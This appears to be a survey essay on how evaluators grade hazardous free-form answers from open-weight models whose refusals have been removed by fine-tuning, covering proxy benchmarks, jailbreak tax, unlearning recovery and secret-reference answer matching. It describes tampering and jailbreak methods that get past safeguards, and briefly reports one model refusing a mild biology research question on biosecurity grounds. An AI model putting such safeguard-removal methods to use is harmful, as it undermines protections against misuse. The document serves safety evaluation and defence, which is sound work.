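# Grading free-form hazardous answers from tampered AI models without publishing the answers

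## Why a dangerous answer is hard to grade

Language models can answer questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, and some correct answers would help a person do serious harm. Developers train their models to refuse such questions. This training is least dependable in open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters (the weights) and train the refusals away. Evaluators who want to know how dangerous such a model could become therefore remove the safeguards themselves, ask the altered model hazardous questions and grade its answers. Grading is difficult because a grader needs a standard for what a correct answer contains, and publishing that standard would spread the hazardous knowledge.

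### Open weights and tampering

Open-weight models are now ordinary commercial products. When Amazon (2026) released its model Ergo on 1 December 2026, it cited customers who wanted to run a model on their own hardware or customize it with their own data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can also switch off any filter that sits outside the model, and that nobody can centrally monitor what they ask it or recall the copies. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

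Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity to undo its safeguards, most often by further training (fine-tuning). Several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive it. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model's safety score stays high after a broad range of strong attacks. They add that this score must be read alongside one for general ability, since a developer could get excellent resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. Their own method withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Casper and colleagues are less optimistic about the field. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside teams trying to break those defences have found that the best withstand several hundred. Even thousands of steps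 might take an attacker only minutes of computing and cost tens of dollars.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1, while preserving at least 90% of the model's original score on a general knowledge test.

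So a test of the model as released measures little more than its manners. It is nonetheless the usual test: Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. What evaluators ought to want is the recovered capability, the hazardous ability a model shows after tampering beyond what it showed before. If $c(\theta)$ is the share of a set of hazardous questions that a model with weights $\theta$ answers correctly, and $\theta'$ stands for the weights after tampering, then

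$$\text{recovered capability} = c(\theta') - c(\theta).$$

The difference does not show whether tampering uncovered knowledge that the refusals had hidden or the fine-tuning data taught the model something new.

The harmfulness scale in *TamperBench* reflects how compliant, specific and convincing an answer is, so a wrong answer can score high if it is confident and detailed. Hossain and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they dropped the requirement that a tampered model keep its general ability. They got models that scored as very harmful but may have been too damaged to help anyone.

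Some newer safeguards widen the gap between a model's willingness to answer and the quality of its answers, because they aim to keep the model ignorant rather than make it refuse. ChinaTechNews.com reported in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, removed cyber-related data from the model's training. An attacker could presumably make such a model willing to answer anything, but measuring its willingness would not show whether the answers were any good.

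### Deciding whether an answer is correct

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, give a compact statement of the task. A model $\mathcal{F}$ receives a question $Q$ and writes a response $R = \mathcal{F}(Q)$. Out of all the texts that it could have written, some set $\mathcal{A}_Q$ consists of correct answers to $Q$. To grade the response is to decide whether

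$$R \in \mathcal{A}_Q.$$

If $\mathcal{A}_Q$ has a single member, a computer can grade an answer by comparing two strings. In mathematics the set may be infinite, because the same quantity can be written in endless ways, but software can often determine that two expressions are equal. A correct explanation in ordinary prose can also be worded in more ways than anyone can list, and software has no similar way to check that two explanations are equivalent.

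A grader who judges answers by their resemblance to a reference answer can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones, as a harmless example shows. Suppose the question is how to make one litre of phosphate-buffered saline, the salt solution in which biologists rinse cells. A standard answer is to dissolve 8 g of sodium chloride, 0.2 g of potassium chloride, 1.44 g of disodium phosphate and 0.24 g of potassium dihydrogen phosphate in about 800 ml of water, bring the pH to 7.4, and top up to a litre. Another correct answer gives molar concentrations instead of weights. A third lists about 2.7 g of disodium phosphate, which is the right weight for the form of the salt that carries seven molecules of water. A fourth is to mix 100 ml of tenfold concentrate with 900 ml of water. These answers share few words and even fewer numbers, but all of them belong to $\mathcal{A}_Q$. Changing 8 g of sodium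 chloride to 80 g in the standard recipe adds only one character but makes the solution useless for rinsing cells, although 80 g is the right amount for a litre of the concentrate.

Multiple choice avoids this problem by reducing $\mathcal{A}_Q$ to one listed option. Tamirisa and colleagues used the multiple-choice WMDP benchmark, whose questions cover expert knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge. But a model that sees the options has an easier task, since it only needs to tell the right option from the wrong ones. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with ten options per question, where guessing yields 10%. On a version of TruthfulQA with two options, it scored 83%.

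These figures show how much a model can exploit the options, which may be more than it does when it also sees the question. The same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when the researchers showed it the options alone without first training it to use this shortcut. The worry is greater for tampered models because evaluators fine-tune them. An evaluator who trains a model on multiple-choice questions to draw out hidden knowledge might teach it the shortcut instead. Chandak and colleagues also compared multiple-choice grades with true grades on a set of hard mathematics problems. On an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, multiple choice reached 0.26, and most of the errors were credit the model had not earned.

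The alternative is a free-form answer, which the model writes without being given options. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Friederike Grosse-Holz and Ole Jorgensen of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, explain why they prefer this format. Free-form questions prevent the model from reaching an answer by elimination, and they resemble how people use chat models, since a person with bad intentions would not supply a list of options that includes the correct one.

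The drawback is that free-form responses are long, typically 100 to 400 words in the institute's tests, and a text of that length is rarely right or wrong as a whole. An answer might get every salt in the buffer right but omit the pH. So in practice, graders use a scale instead of a yes-or-no test of membership in $\mathcal{A}_Q$. The institute's scale has grades for correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and a separate one for no answer.

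Chandak and colleagues also assume that one can determine whether a response is true. A grader who doubts the buffer answer can easily check it by mixing the buffer and measuring the pH. Graders cannot responsibly try out a hazardous procedure, so they must rely on the literature or an expert's judgment, either of which may be wrong or omit the detail that matters.

### What a test can leak

The other half of the difficulty is that a dangerous answer can be an information hazard, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the possibility of its spreading, where the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, pose a data hazard. A general idea poses an idea hazard if a capable person could fill in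 the details. Drawing attention to something potent creates an attention hazard even when the facts are already public, because an adversary has countless avenues to search and knowing where to look shortens the search. On Bostrom's account, the risk of publishing a test is reduced but not removed when everything in it is already in the open literature, a reason evaluators sometimes give for publishing.

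Five parts of a graded test can leak: the questions, the answer key, the rubric, the model's answers and the grader's written reasons. We can see how they differ by imagining that the buffer is dangerous.

The answer key, a set of answers accepted as correct, is the most obvious data hazard because it would contain complete instructions that someone competent had checked. A key to hundreds of questions on one subject is more dangerous than the same answers taken separately, since a reader doesn't need to know what to look up or whom to believe. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) compares questions published with their correct answers to a public "FAQ" on the dangerous topic.

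A rubric is a list of criteria a grader uses to score an answer, and its hazard depends almost entirely on how it is written. A reader learns very little from "Names each salt and gives an amount." But "Gives 7 to 9 g of sodium chloride per litre; no credit for stirring the salts into a full litre of water" contains the recipe, its tolerance and a beginner's mistake. A rubric like this may be more useful to a novice than the answer key, because it shows which details matter.

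A grader's reasons can reveal the right answer by correcting a wrong one. For example, if a model proposes 80 g of sodium chloride, the grader might note that this is the amount for the concentrate and that the working solution needs 8 g. But evaluators can't simply do without the reasons. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen use a model judge, a language model that assigns grades, and instruct it to think step by step before choosing a grade because that made its grades noticeably better. They published their instructions to the judge but blacked out both worked examples of grading.

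Bostrom's definition covers only true information, and much of what a tampered model writes may be false. If it writes twenty recipes for the buffer and nineteen are wrong, they are of little use to a person who cannot tell which one to trust. Once the grades are published with them, though, the answers with full marks amount to a second answer key. Because the weights are public, anyone could tamper with the model and obtain the same text, but an attacker would still have to do the tampering and would still lack the expert's verdict on which answers work.

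Questions usually leak the least information. From "How do you make a litre of phosphate-buffered saline?" a reader learns only that the solution is worth making, which is an attention hazard. "Why should you leave the tenfold concentrate at about pH 6.8 and not adjust it to 7.4?" gives away a working detail before anyone answers, but it is also a better test of real understanding. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen advise evaluators to derive questions from a model of the risk and to include common misconceptions where that suits the user they have in mind. A full set of such questions would show what the specialists fear most.

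### Four demands that conflict

Ideally, according to Bricman, outsiders should be able to verify the knowledge they already have on a topic without gaining any more. Evaluators who try to approach this ideal need validity, secrecy, low cost and checkability by others, and achieving one tends to make another harder.

A valid grade tracks whether the answer would work. This requires realistic questions and specific grading guidance, the materials that leak most, and it also requires revision. The UK institute usually puts its questions through two or three rounds in which people or AI systems attempt them and the evaluators rewrite anything ambiguous. When the subject is hazardous, everyone who takes part in a round is one more person who has seen the material. Bostrom noted that secrecy also carries a risk, because a clumsy attempt to conceal an idea can persuade an adversary that it is valuable.

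Expert graders could apply much of the standard from memory, but Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that having experts grade every response was too slow and expensive. Tampering multiplies the work. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations of each attack, so nine attacks yield 360 altered versions of a single model. If an evaluator asked each version 200 questions and, as the institute typically does, collected five answers to each, there would be 360,000 answers, too many for experts to grade. A model judge could grade them, but someone must first write the guidance down and put it in the judge's instructions. If the judge runs on another company's servers, the guidance must be sent there as well.

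Checkability is the requirement that conflicts most with secrecy. *ChemArgus* (2026), a benchmark for harmless chemistry, archives every problem, model output, request to the judge and verdict, so anyone who doubts a score can trace it to the rubric points behind it. For a dangerous subject, the same archive would hold all five leaks in one place. Keeping the whole evaluation secret also has drawbacks. Bricman warns that compulsory closed testing could erode trust, and grading errors do harm in either direction, since underestimating a model's danger leaves a dangerous model in circulation and overestimating it deprives people of a useful one.

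An outsider who doubts the results of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests cannot rerun the grading. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that versions of the model altered not to refuse seemed able to assemble risky biological information at every stage the questions covered. OpenAI wrote the questions and detailed rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced with dangerous biological agents. The grader was a version of o1-preview from before OpenAI added its safety measures, and OpenAI validated it against a trusted biosecurity expert.

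## Harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones

The simplest way to publish a test without publishing hazardous answers is to use proxy questions, which are harmless or less harmful questions whose scores evaluators expect to correlate with hazardous knowledge. The answer key can be public, so outsiders can rerun the grading and dispute it. But the test doesn't measure hazardous ability directly, so someone has to argue that the scores are evidence of it.

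Proxy questions come in three kinds. Some ask for background knowledge that a person would need before attempting anything dangerous. Others test the same skill that a dangerous project requires, but on a harmless organism or procedure. Researchers can also train a model to refuse or forget a harmless subject, such as school arithmetic, and measure how much of its performance returns when they undo that training.

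### Background knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of background knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and consultants worked out the steps an attacker would take, then wrote multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of hazardous knowledge. If phosphate-buffered saline were the dangerous substance, a precursor question might ask why cells burst in pure water, a neighbour question how to make a different buffer, and a component question what the phosphate salts do.

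The WMDP paper describes 4,157 questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. Tamirisa and colleagues used a version with 3,668. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question for quality. The WMDP team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts screen every biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on export controls. This screening makes the benchmark publishable, but it also deliberately excludes the knowledge that evaluators worry about most.

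### The same skill on a harmless object

An attacker with a list of instructions would still have to work out what went wrong when an experiment failed, and evaluators can test that skill with questions about ordinary laboratory work. A question might describe a researcher who rinses cells with phosphate-buffered saline and finds them shrivelled, and ask why. A good answer is that the researcher forgot to dilute the saline, which was a tenfold concentrate.

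ProtocolQA, part of a set of biology tests called LAB-Bench, uses such stand-in questions. Each presents a published protocol with a step altered or removed, and the test-taker must say what to change to fix the result. The original is multiple choice. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's open-ended version, in which the model writes a short answer and GPT-4o grades it. The human baseline is 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Because the correct protocols are online, OpenAI had to block certain websites for any model that could browse.

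OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to get around that weakness. PhD biologists wrote out protocols that they had used themselves and that were not online. Any protocol inspired by a publication had to differ from it in at least several steps. For each protocol, the biologists wrote three short-answer questions, each of which introduced a mistake and described the result. They favoured details that people learn by doing, such as how to homogenize a tissue. They submitted more than 100 protocols, and OpenAI kept 52 after a quality check, for a total of 156 questions. Twelve other PhD biologists then answered one question per protocol, and OpenAI tested models on the same 52 questions. The bar was again the 80th-percentile expert's score, and gpt-oss fell short of it even after OpenAI had tampered with the model.

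Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts proxies into tiers by how close they come to the real hazard. Before releasing Code World Model, an open-weight model for programming, Meta compared it with three existing open-weight models. The first tier consists of public tests, including WMDP, ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench. In BioLP-Bench, a model must find the one mistake that would ruin a protocol. The second tier consists of private tests of dual-use skills, such as SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, and the third consists of private tests of high-risk work.

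Even Meta's own tests for the high-risk tier use stand-ins. For its BioProtocol Proxy, experts chose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones, wrote 60 full protocols for obtaining and growing them, and derived 400 multiple-choice questions. Meta still keeps the questions private. The protocols would presumably be useful to someone who knew which dangerous organism each low-risk one stood for.

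### Harmless subjects behind a lock

Neither kind of proxy is much use for studying tampering, because models rarely refuse harmless questions. Of the four main biology tests that Wallace and colleagues used, gpt-oss refused a substantial share of questions only on the free-form set written with Gryphon Scientific. Researchers have therefore added safeguards to harmless subjects so they can study what happens when those safeguards are removed.

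Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, wanted to know whether the answers people extract from a safeguarded model are any good. They measured how well Llama 3.1 models solved school mathematics problems and answered WMDP's biology questions, both of which have public answers. They then made the models refuse these subjects, either by instruction or by fine-tuning, and tried eight ways of breaking the refusals. For each they recorded the attempt rate, which is the share of questions the model tried to answer, and the accuracy when attempted, the share of those attempts that were correct. The tax is the fraction of the original accuracy that the attack destroyed:

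$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when attempted}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model originally solved 93.9% of the mathematics problems. One attack, which uses a second model to reword the request, cut accuracy by 91% in relative terms, so only about 8% of the attempted answers were right. Fine-tuning, the attack most relevant to open-weight models, reduced accuracy only slightly. How often an attack got an answer had no clear relation to how much it reduced accuracy.

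A refusal that researchers added quickly may not behave like one that a developer trained in carefully. To check, Nikolić and colleagues reworded school mathematics problems to mention bombs or drugs, which triggered Claude 3.5 Haiku's own refusals without changing the answers. Because strange wording alone might confuse a model, they also made a control version about unicorns and magic potions. Relative to that control, the worst attack cut accuracy by 26%. This is much less than 91%, but the models and problems also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the type of refusal.

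The last section left a question open: when a tampered model answers more questions correctly, did the tampering uncover knowledge or teach it? Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a neat way to tell. They studied unlearning, which is training meant to delete knowledge from a model. One of their subjects was the years in which major events of the twentieth century happened. After unlearning all of these facts, they retrained the model on four fifths of them (628 facts) and tested it on the other 157. Knowing the year of one event hardly helps anyone guess the year of another, so if the model gets the held-out facts right, it must have kept them all along. They calculated

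$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

The original model gets the same retraining so that practice with the question format doesn't count as recovered knowledge. For facts that models had learned in their original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every tested unlearning method that left the model's other abilities mostly intact.

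Deeb and Roger also used invented people with random birthdays, so no fact can be inferred from another. But a model has to learn invented facts by fine-tuning, and their results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on such facts than it would on knowledge from the original training. The same worry applies to TOFU, which *REBEL* (2026) used to test whether a model can forget the biographies of fictitious people while still answering similar questions about others.

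More recent methods may do better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained an unlearned model on two of five topics of harmless facts and tested it on the other three. After 1,000 steps of retraining, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions correctly. That could mean the facts were gone, or that retraining on two topics is a weak way to bring back the other three.

### From a proxy score to a dangerous ability

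Locked subjects are a good way to test attacks and safeguards, but they reveal nothing about what a model knows of dangerous biology. For that, evaluators have to rely on the other proxies, and their argument needs four premises:

1. The score reflects what the model knows about the proxy subject.
2. Knowledge of the proxy subject goes together with knowledge of the dangerous one.
3. Tampering affects both in the same way.
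4. A person who has the right text can act on it.

A score can overstate or understate what a model knows. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested models that had supposedly forgotten WMDP's subject matter. Rephrasing the questions or giving the models five worked examples raised accuracy more than tenfold in some cases. The original low scores had reflected the format of the questions rather than ignorance.

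High scores can also mislead, because anyone who tampers with a model can train it on public proxies. Wallace and colleagues included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and BioLP-Bench in their training data when they tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. This was sensible for a simulated attacker, but it made those tests unreliable measures of the resulting model. TroubleshootingBench avoids this problem only as long as its protocols stay off the internet. There is therefore a reason to keep even a harmless test secret, although a leak would damage only the test's usefulness.

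The second premise is really two claims. Write $P$ for having the proxy knowledge and $H$ for having the hazardous ability. To conclude from a low score that a model is safe, an evaluator needs

$$H \Rightarrow P,$$

meaning that nobody could have the dangerous ability without the proxy knowledge. To conclude from a high score that a model is dangerous, the evaluator needs the converse, $P \Rightarrow H$, which is much harder to defend. Li and colleagues say themselves that a model with a high WMDP score may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, agree that low scores are reassuring and high ones ambiguous. They think that many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz.

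The low-score argument works well for precursors and components, because a person presumably needs them. It doesn't work well for neighbours, because a model could correctly explain how to make one buffer but not another. A low score on neighbours is therefore weak evidence that the model can't answer the dangerous questions.

Li and colleagues tested the link directly. They had removed 122 biology questions during screening as too sensitive, and they used these as a private test for two models, each before and after unlearning. Each model's accuracy on the private questions was close to its accuracy on WMDP, and unlearning lowered both. This is the best evidence that WMDP scores track more hazardous knowledge than the benchmark itself contains. However, it comes from only two models, and the private questions came from the same project, with the same threat models and multiple-choice format.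 The result shows that WMDP predicts scores on more sensitive questions of the same kind, but not whether it predicts the quality of a free-form plan.

Batalis (2026) objects to troubleshooting proxies in *What Did We Actually Measure?* because spotting an error planted in a published protocol is not direct evidence that a model can help with a failed experiment. Ho and Berg add that a real attacker could look up the correct public protocol, so the model's ability to repair a corrupted one would hardly matter. This second objection applies less to TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols were not online, but that benchmark still uses planted mistakes.

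Meta's results give a rough idea of how far different proxies agree. The table shows accuracy in per cent on four of its tests.

| Test | Tier | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | Public | 86.4 | 83.2 | 86.3 | 78.1 |
| BioLP-Bench (free-form) | Public | 15.9 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 17.7 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Private, dual-use | 27.3 | 25.7 | 40.7 | 23.8 |
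| BioProtocol Proxy | Private, high-risk | 46.0 | 51.0 | 50.3 | 43.6 |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b have indistinguishable scores on WMDP, but gpt-oss is nine points ahead on BioLP-Bench, well beyond the margin of error, and thirteen points ahead on the virology test. Every model does well on WMDP, so it can't show which is better at biology. Qwen3-Coder ranks first on the BioProtocol Proxy, though its lead over gpt-oss is far too small to be meaningful. With only four models, the comparison supports few further conclusions.

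The third premise, that tampering affects both subjects alike, is the weakest for open-weight models. Suppose a model refuses all dangerous questions and answers all harmless ones. Removing the refusals might raise its score on dangerous questions from zero to 60% but leave its proxy score unchanged, so the proxy would show no recovered capability. Meta's report has this limitation because Meta tested the models without malicious fine-tuning and left that for future work.

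Safeguards that delete knowledge cause the opposite error. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to a small model called Zephyr-7B, its WMDP biology score dropped from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its general knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. An evaluator who used college biology as the proxy would have missed the change. A proxy can still help catch clumsy tampering by showing whether an attack has also damaged the model's knowledge of harmless biology.

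### From correct text to laboratory success

By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. Nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments. To find out, the research group Active Site recruited 153 novices in mid-2025 and gave them eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks modelled on a virology workflow. All of them had internet access, and half could also use language models.

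Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* found that the models gave no statistically significant advantage in completing all three core tasks, though it found signs of modest help with individual ones. Many readers took this as proof that hands-on skill was the obstacle. If so, grading written answers more accurately would help little, since even perfect text would not enable a novice to do the work.

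Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and lab notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and reached a different conclusion about one task. Participants had to choose DNA fragments from a bank, pick a method for joining them, and join them at the bench. Of the 77 participants in the language model group, 60 requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of those as having chosen correctly. Only 12 produced the right DNA, which suggested that about four in five had failed at the bench.

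But many of the 56 had requested other fragments as well as the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more had the right fragments but used the wrong method. The remaining 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. That is a success rate of 41%, about twice the rate based on the original count.

The models had often given wrong advice on this purely computational step, which explains part of the failure. The 41% is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody can know how the other 31 would have done at the bench with the right plan. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Practical skill clearly mattered too, since 17 of the 29 with a workable plan still failed.

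The reanalysis strengthens the case for checking correctness when grading answers, since errors in the text had consequences in the lab. It also gives less reason to treat a high benchmark score as a sign of reliable help, because the models of mid-2025 had excellent scores and still misled beginners, especially those who wrote poor prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they expect future trials to show more benefit. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. Their argument is an informed judgment based on long laboratory experience, not the result of a trial with 2026 models.

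### Public proxies and the models of 2026

Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that leading models had outscored human experts on most public biology benchmarks and were close to the maximum score. WMDP is therefore of little use for measuring how capable the strongest models are. Evaluators can still use it to check whether a safeguard removed knowledge, which should produce a low score, provided they rephrase the questions and retrain the model before trusting that score.

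Scores on free-form protocol questions have more room to rise. The best of Meta's four models found the fatal mistake in only a quarter of BioLP-Bench's protocols. Those are not the strongest open-weight models of late 2026, however, and an informal test suggests how much newer ones have improved. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), an expert molecular biologist asked several models with access to literature search to research how a soap-like plant compound helps remove human DNA from clinical samples. The expert gave two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 85% each, and the closed model Claude Opus 5 75%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds.

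The ranking means little because it rests on one question and one grader, and Kimi K3 itself dropped to 75% at a lower effort setting. But even without tampering, the open-weight models wrote reports that a specialist rated highly. Evaluators who want a harmless test that such models still fail will have to draw on experience that nobody has written down, and replace the questions once they become public.

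## Comparing answers with a secret reference answer

Evaluators who distrust proxies can ask the tampered model the hazardous questions directly and keep the correct answers secret. An expert writes a reference answer to each question, and a language model grades the tampered model's answer by comparing it with the reference. Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching and provide the best evidence that it works.

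### Matching and judging

Suppose the question is which gas makes bread dough rise, and the reference answer is "carbon dioxide". The tested model sees only the question and writes a paragraph about yeast. A second model, the matcher, receives the question $Q$, the paragraph $R$ and the reference answer $a$. It returns 1 if $R$ gives the same answer as $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. The average over all questions is the tested model's accuracy. In symbols, the matcher decides whether

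$$R \equiv a \quad \text{given } Q.$$

A model judge without a reference answer has to decide whether the response $R$ is in $\mathcal{A}_Q$, the set of all correct answers. In a question about yeast, for example, this requires knowledge of what yeast gives off, while the matcher only has to recognize "CO₂" as another name for carbon dioxide.

Chandak and colleagues instruct the matcher not to assess whether the response is correct. A response matches if it covers everything in the reference answer, even in different words. It may be more specific, so the response "Labrador" matches the reference "dog". Numbers match if they differ by less than 1%.

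Someone has to choose such rules, because whether two answers are the same depends on the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which are different answers to an exact problem but may be the same answer to an applied one. Its system turns a matcher's recurring mistakes on 5,000 practice examples into written rules, some of them as program code. It averaged 93% accuracy on four tests of matching, compared with 91% for the same model with the tests' standard instructions and 57% for a program that looks for identical text. Rules about rounding and units reveal nothing about a hazardous answer, so evaluators could publish them and still keep the answer key secret.

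### Agreement with known grades

Raw agreement can make a useless grader look good. If 70% of a model's answers are correct, a grader that passes everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore use Scott's pi, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2.$$

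Here $P_o$ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and $p$ and $q$ are the shares each passes. For the grader that passes everything, $p = 0.7$ and $q = 1$, so $P_e$ is 0.745 and pi is about −0.18, slightly worse than chance.

The 0.26 mentioned earlier for multiple choice is Scott's pi for one model's results on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The researchers also tried other grading methods on the same problems.

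| Way of grading | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, taking the option the model finds most probable | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, all options shown | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, each option assessed separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, no reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as matcher | 0.98 |

Having a reference answer helped more than using a model almost 400 times as large (DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion parameters and Qwen3-1.7B has 1.7 billion). The cleanest comparison uses the same model, DeepSeek v3, as judge and as matcher. If two graders each pass about half of the answers, a pi of 0.72 means they disagree on about one answer in seven, and 0.98 means one in a hundred.

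Two of the researchers graded answers in ordinary prose by hand. They used questions from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions, and collected about 800 responses on each from four models. They kept only the questions that both graders considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. The larger recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference answer did clearly worse. When DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini acted as judges, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct. In a test of dangerous knowledge, such a judge would credit a tampered model with knowledge it lacks.

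The human graders also worked from the reference answers, because nobody is an expert in all of these subjects. The result therefore shows that matchers compare two texts about as well as people do, but not that the reference answers are correct. A mistake in a reference answer would mislead both people and matchers.

### A matcher on an isolated machine

For hazardous questions, the small size of a good matcher is as important as its accuracy. A model with four billion parameters takes up about 8 GB of memory at the usual precision, so it can run on an ordinary workstation with no network connection. Evaluators can keep the key, the tampered model's answers and the matcher on the same machine. Staff could still copy or lose the key, but no outside company has to receive it. Evaluators who hold the matcher's weights can also repeat the grading years later, because no company can change or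 retire their copy.

Grading without an answer key saves evaluators from writing one, but the judge model must then be able to tell whether answers on a hazardous subject are correct. That usually requires a much stronger model, and many of the strongest run only on their developers' servers. Evaluators who used one of these would have to send the tampered model's answers to its developer.

Some small models are poor matchers. Chandak and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B, from 2023, agreed with human grades only about as well as multiple choice did. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) compared four matchers on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Gemma-2-2B gave much higher scores than the other three on GPQA-Diamond and passed every answer in some groups of questions. Evaluators should therefore check the matcher they intend to use against human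 grades on harmless questions.

Training can make small models better at comparing answers. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to match scientific answers and tested them on 2,500 comparisons, chosen largely because other models disagreed about them. Their four-billion-parameter model was right on 85.4%, about the same as GPT-5 at 84.9%, while the general-purpose Qwen3-4B scored 74.4%. The training and test examples came from the same collection process, so the advantage may be smaller on other data.

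### From science questions to hazardous ones

None of these question sets is hazardous, but the results probably carry over to hazardous ones, because a matcher compares texts, and recognizing two names for the same reagent is presumably no harder when the reagent is dangerous. Zheng and colleagues' small matcher was right on 83% of the disputed comparisons in chemistry and 91% in biology.

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested matchers on about 4,000 expert-level questions, with less reassuring results. Three general-purpose Qwen2.5 models were right on 86–90% of the chemistry comparisons but only 55–69% in biology. They had to reply within eight tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room to reason first. Zheng and colleagues found that reasoning makes matchers more accurate. Matchers trained for the task scored 87–90% in biology under the same limit. For biology,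 evaluators should use a trained matcher or let a general one reason before it answers.

A matcher can also grade by its own knowledge instead of the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with false ones and asked matchers to grade strictly by the reference. Half of the answers agreed with the reference, so guessing would have scored 50%. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of GPT-4o, which Wallace and colleagues used to grade short answers about laboratory protocols, fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the false reference was a random term of the same type. With plausible false references, it fell to 77.1%. The matchers often rejected answers that agreed with the reference because the reference contradicted what they had learned in training. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only one or two points. Larger models were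 not consistently better, and asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem. However, a version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason lost far less accuracy than the ordinary version.

The practical risk is that a matcher will reject a correct answer when the reference is true but surprising. For example, if the reference gives pH 6.8 for the tenfold buffer concentrate, a matcher trained mostly on text that gives 7.4 might mark 6.8 wrong. Evaluators could check how reliable their own matcher is by repeating the swap on harmless questions.

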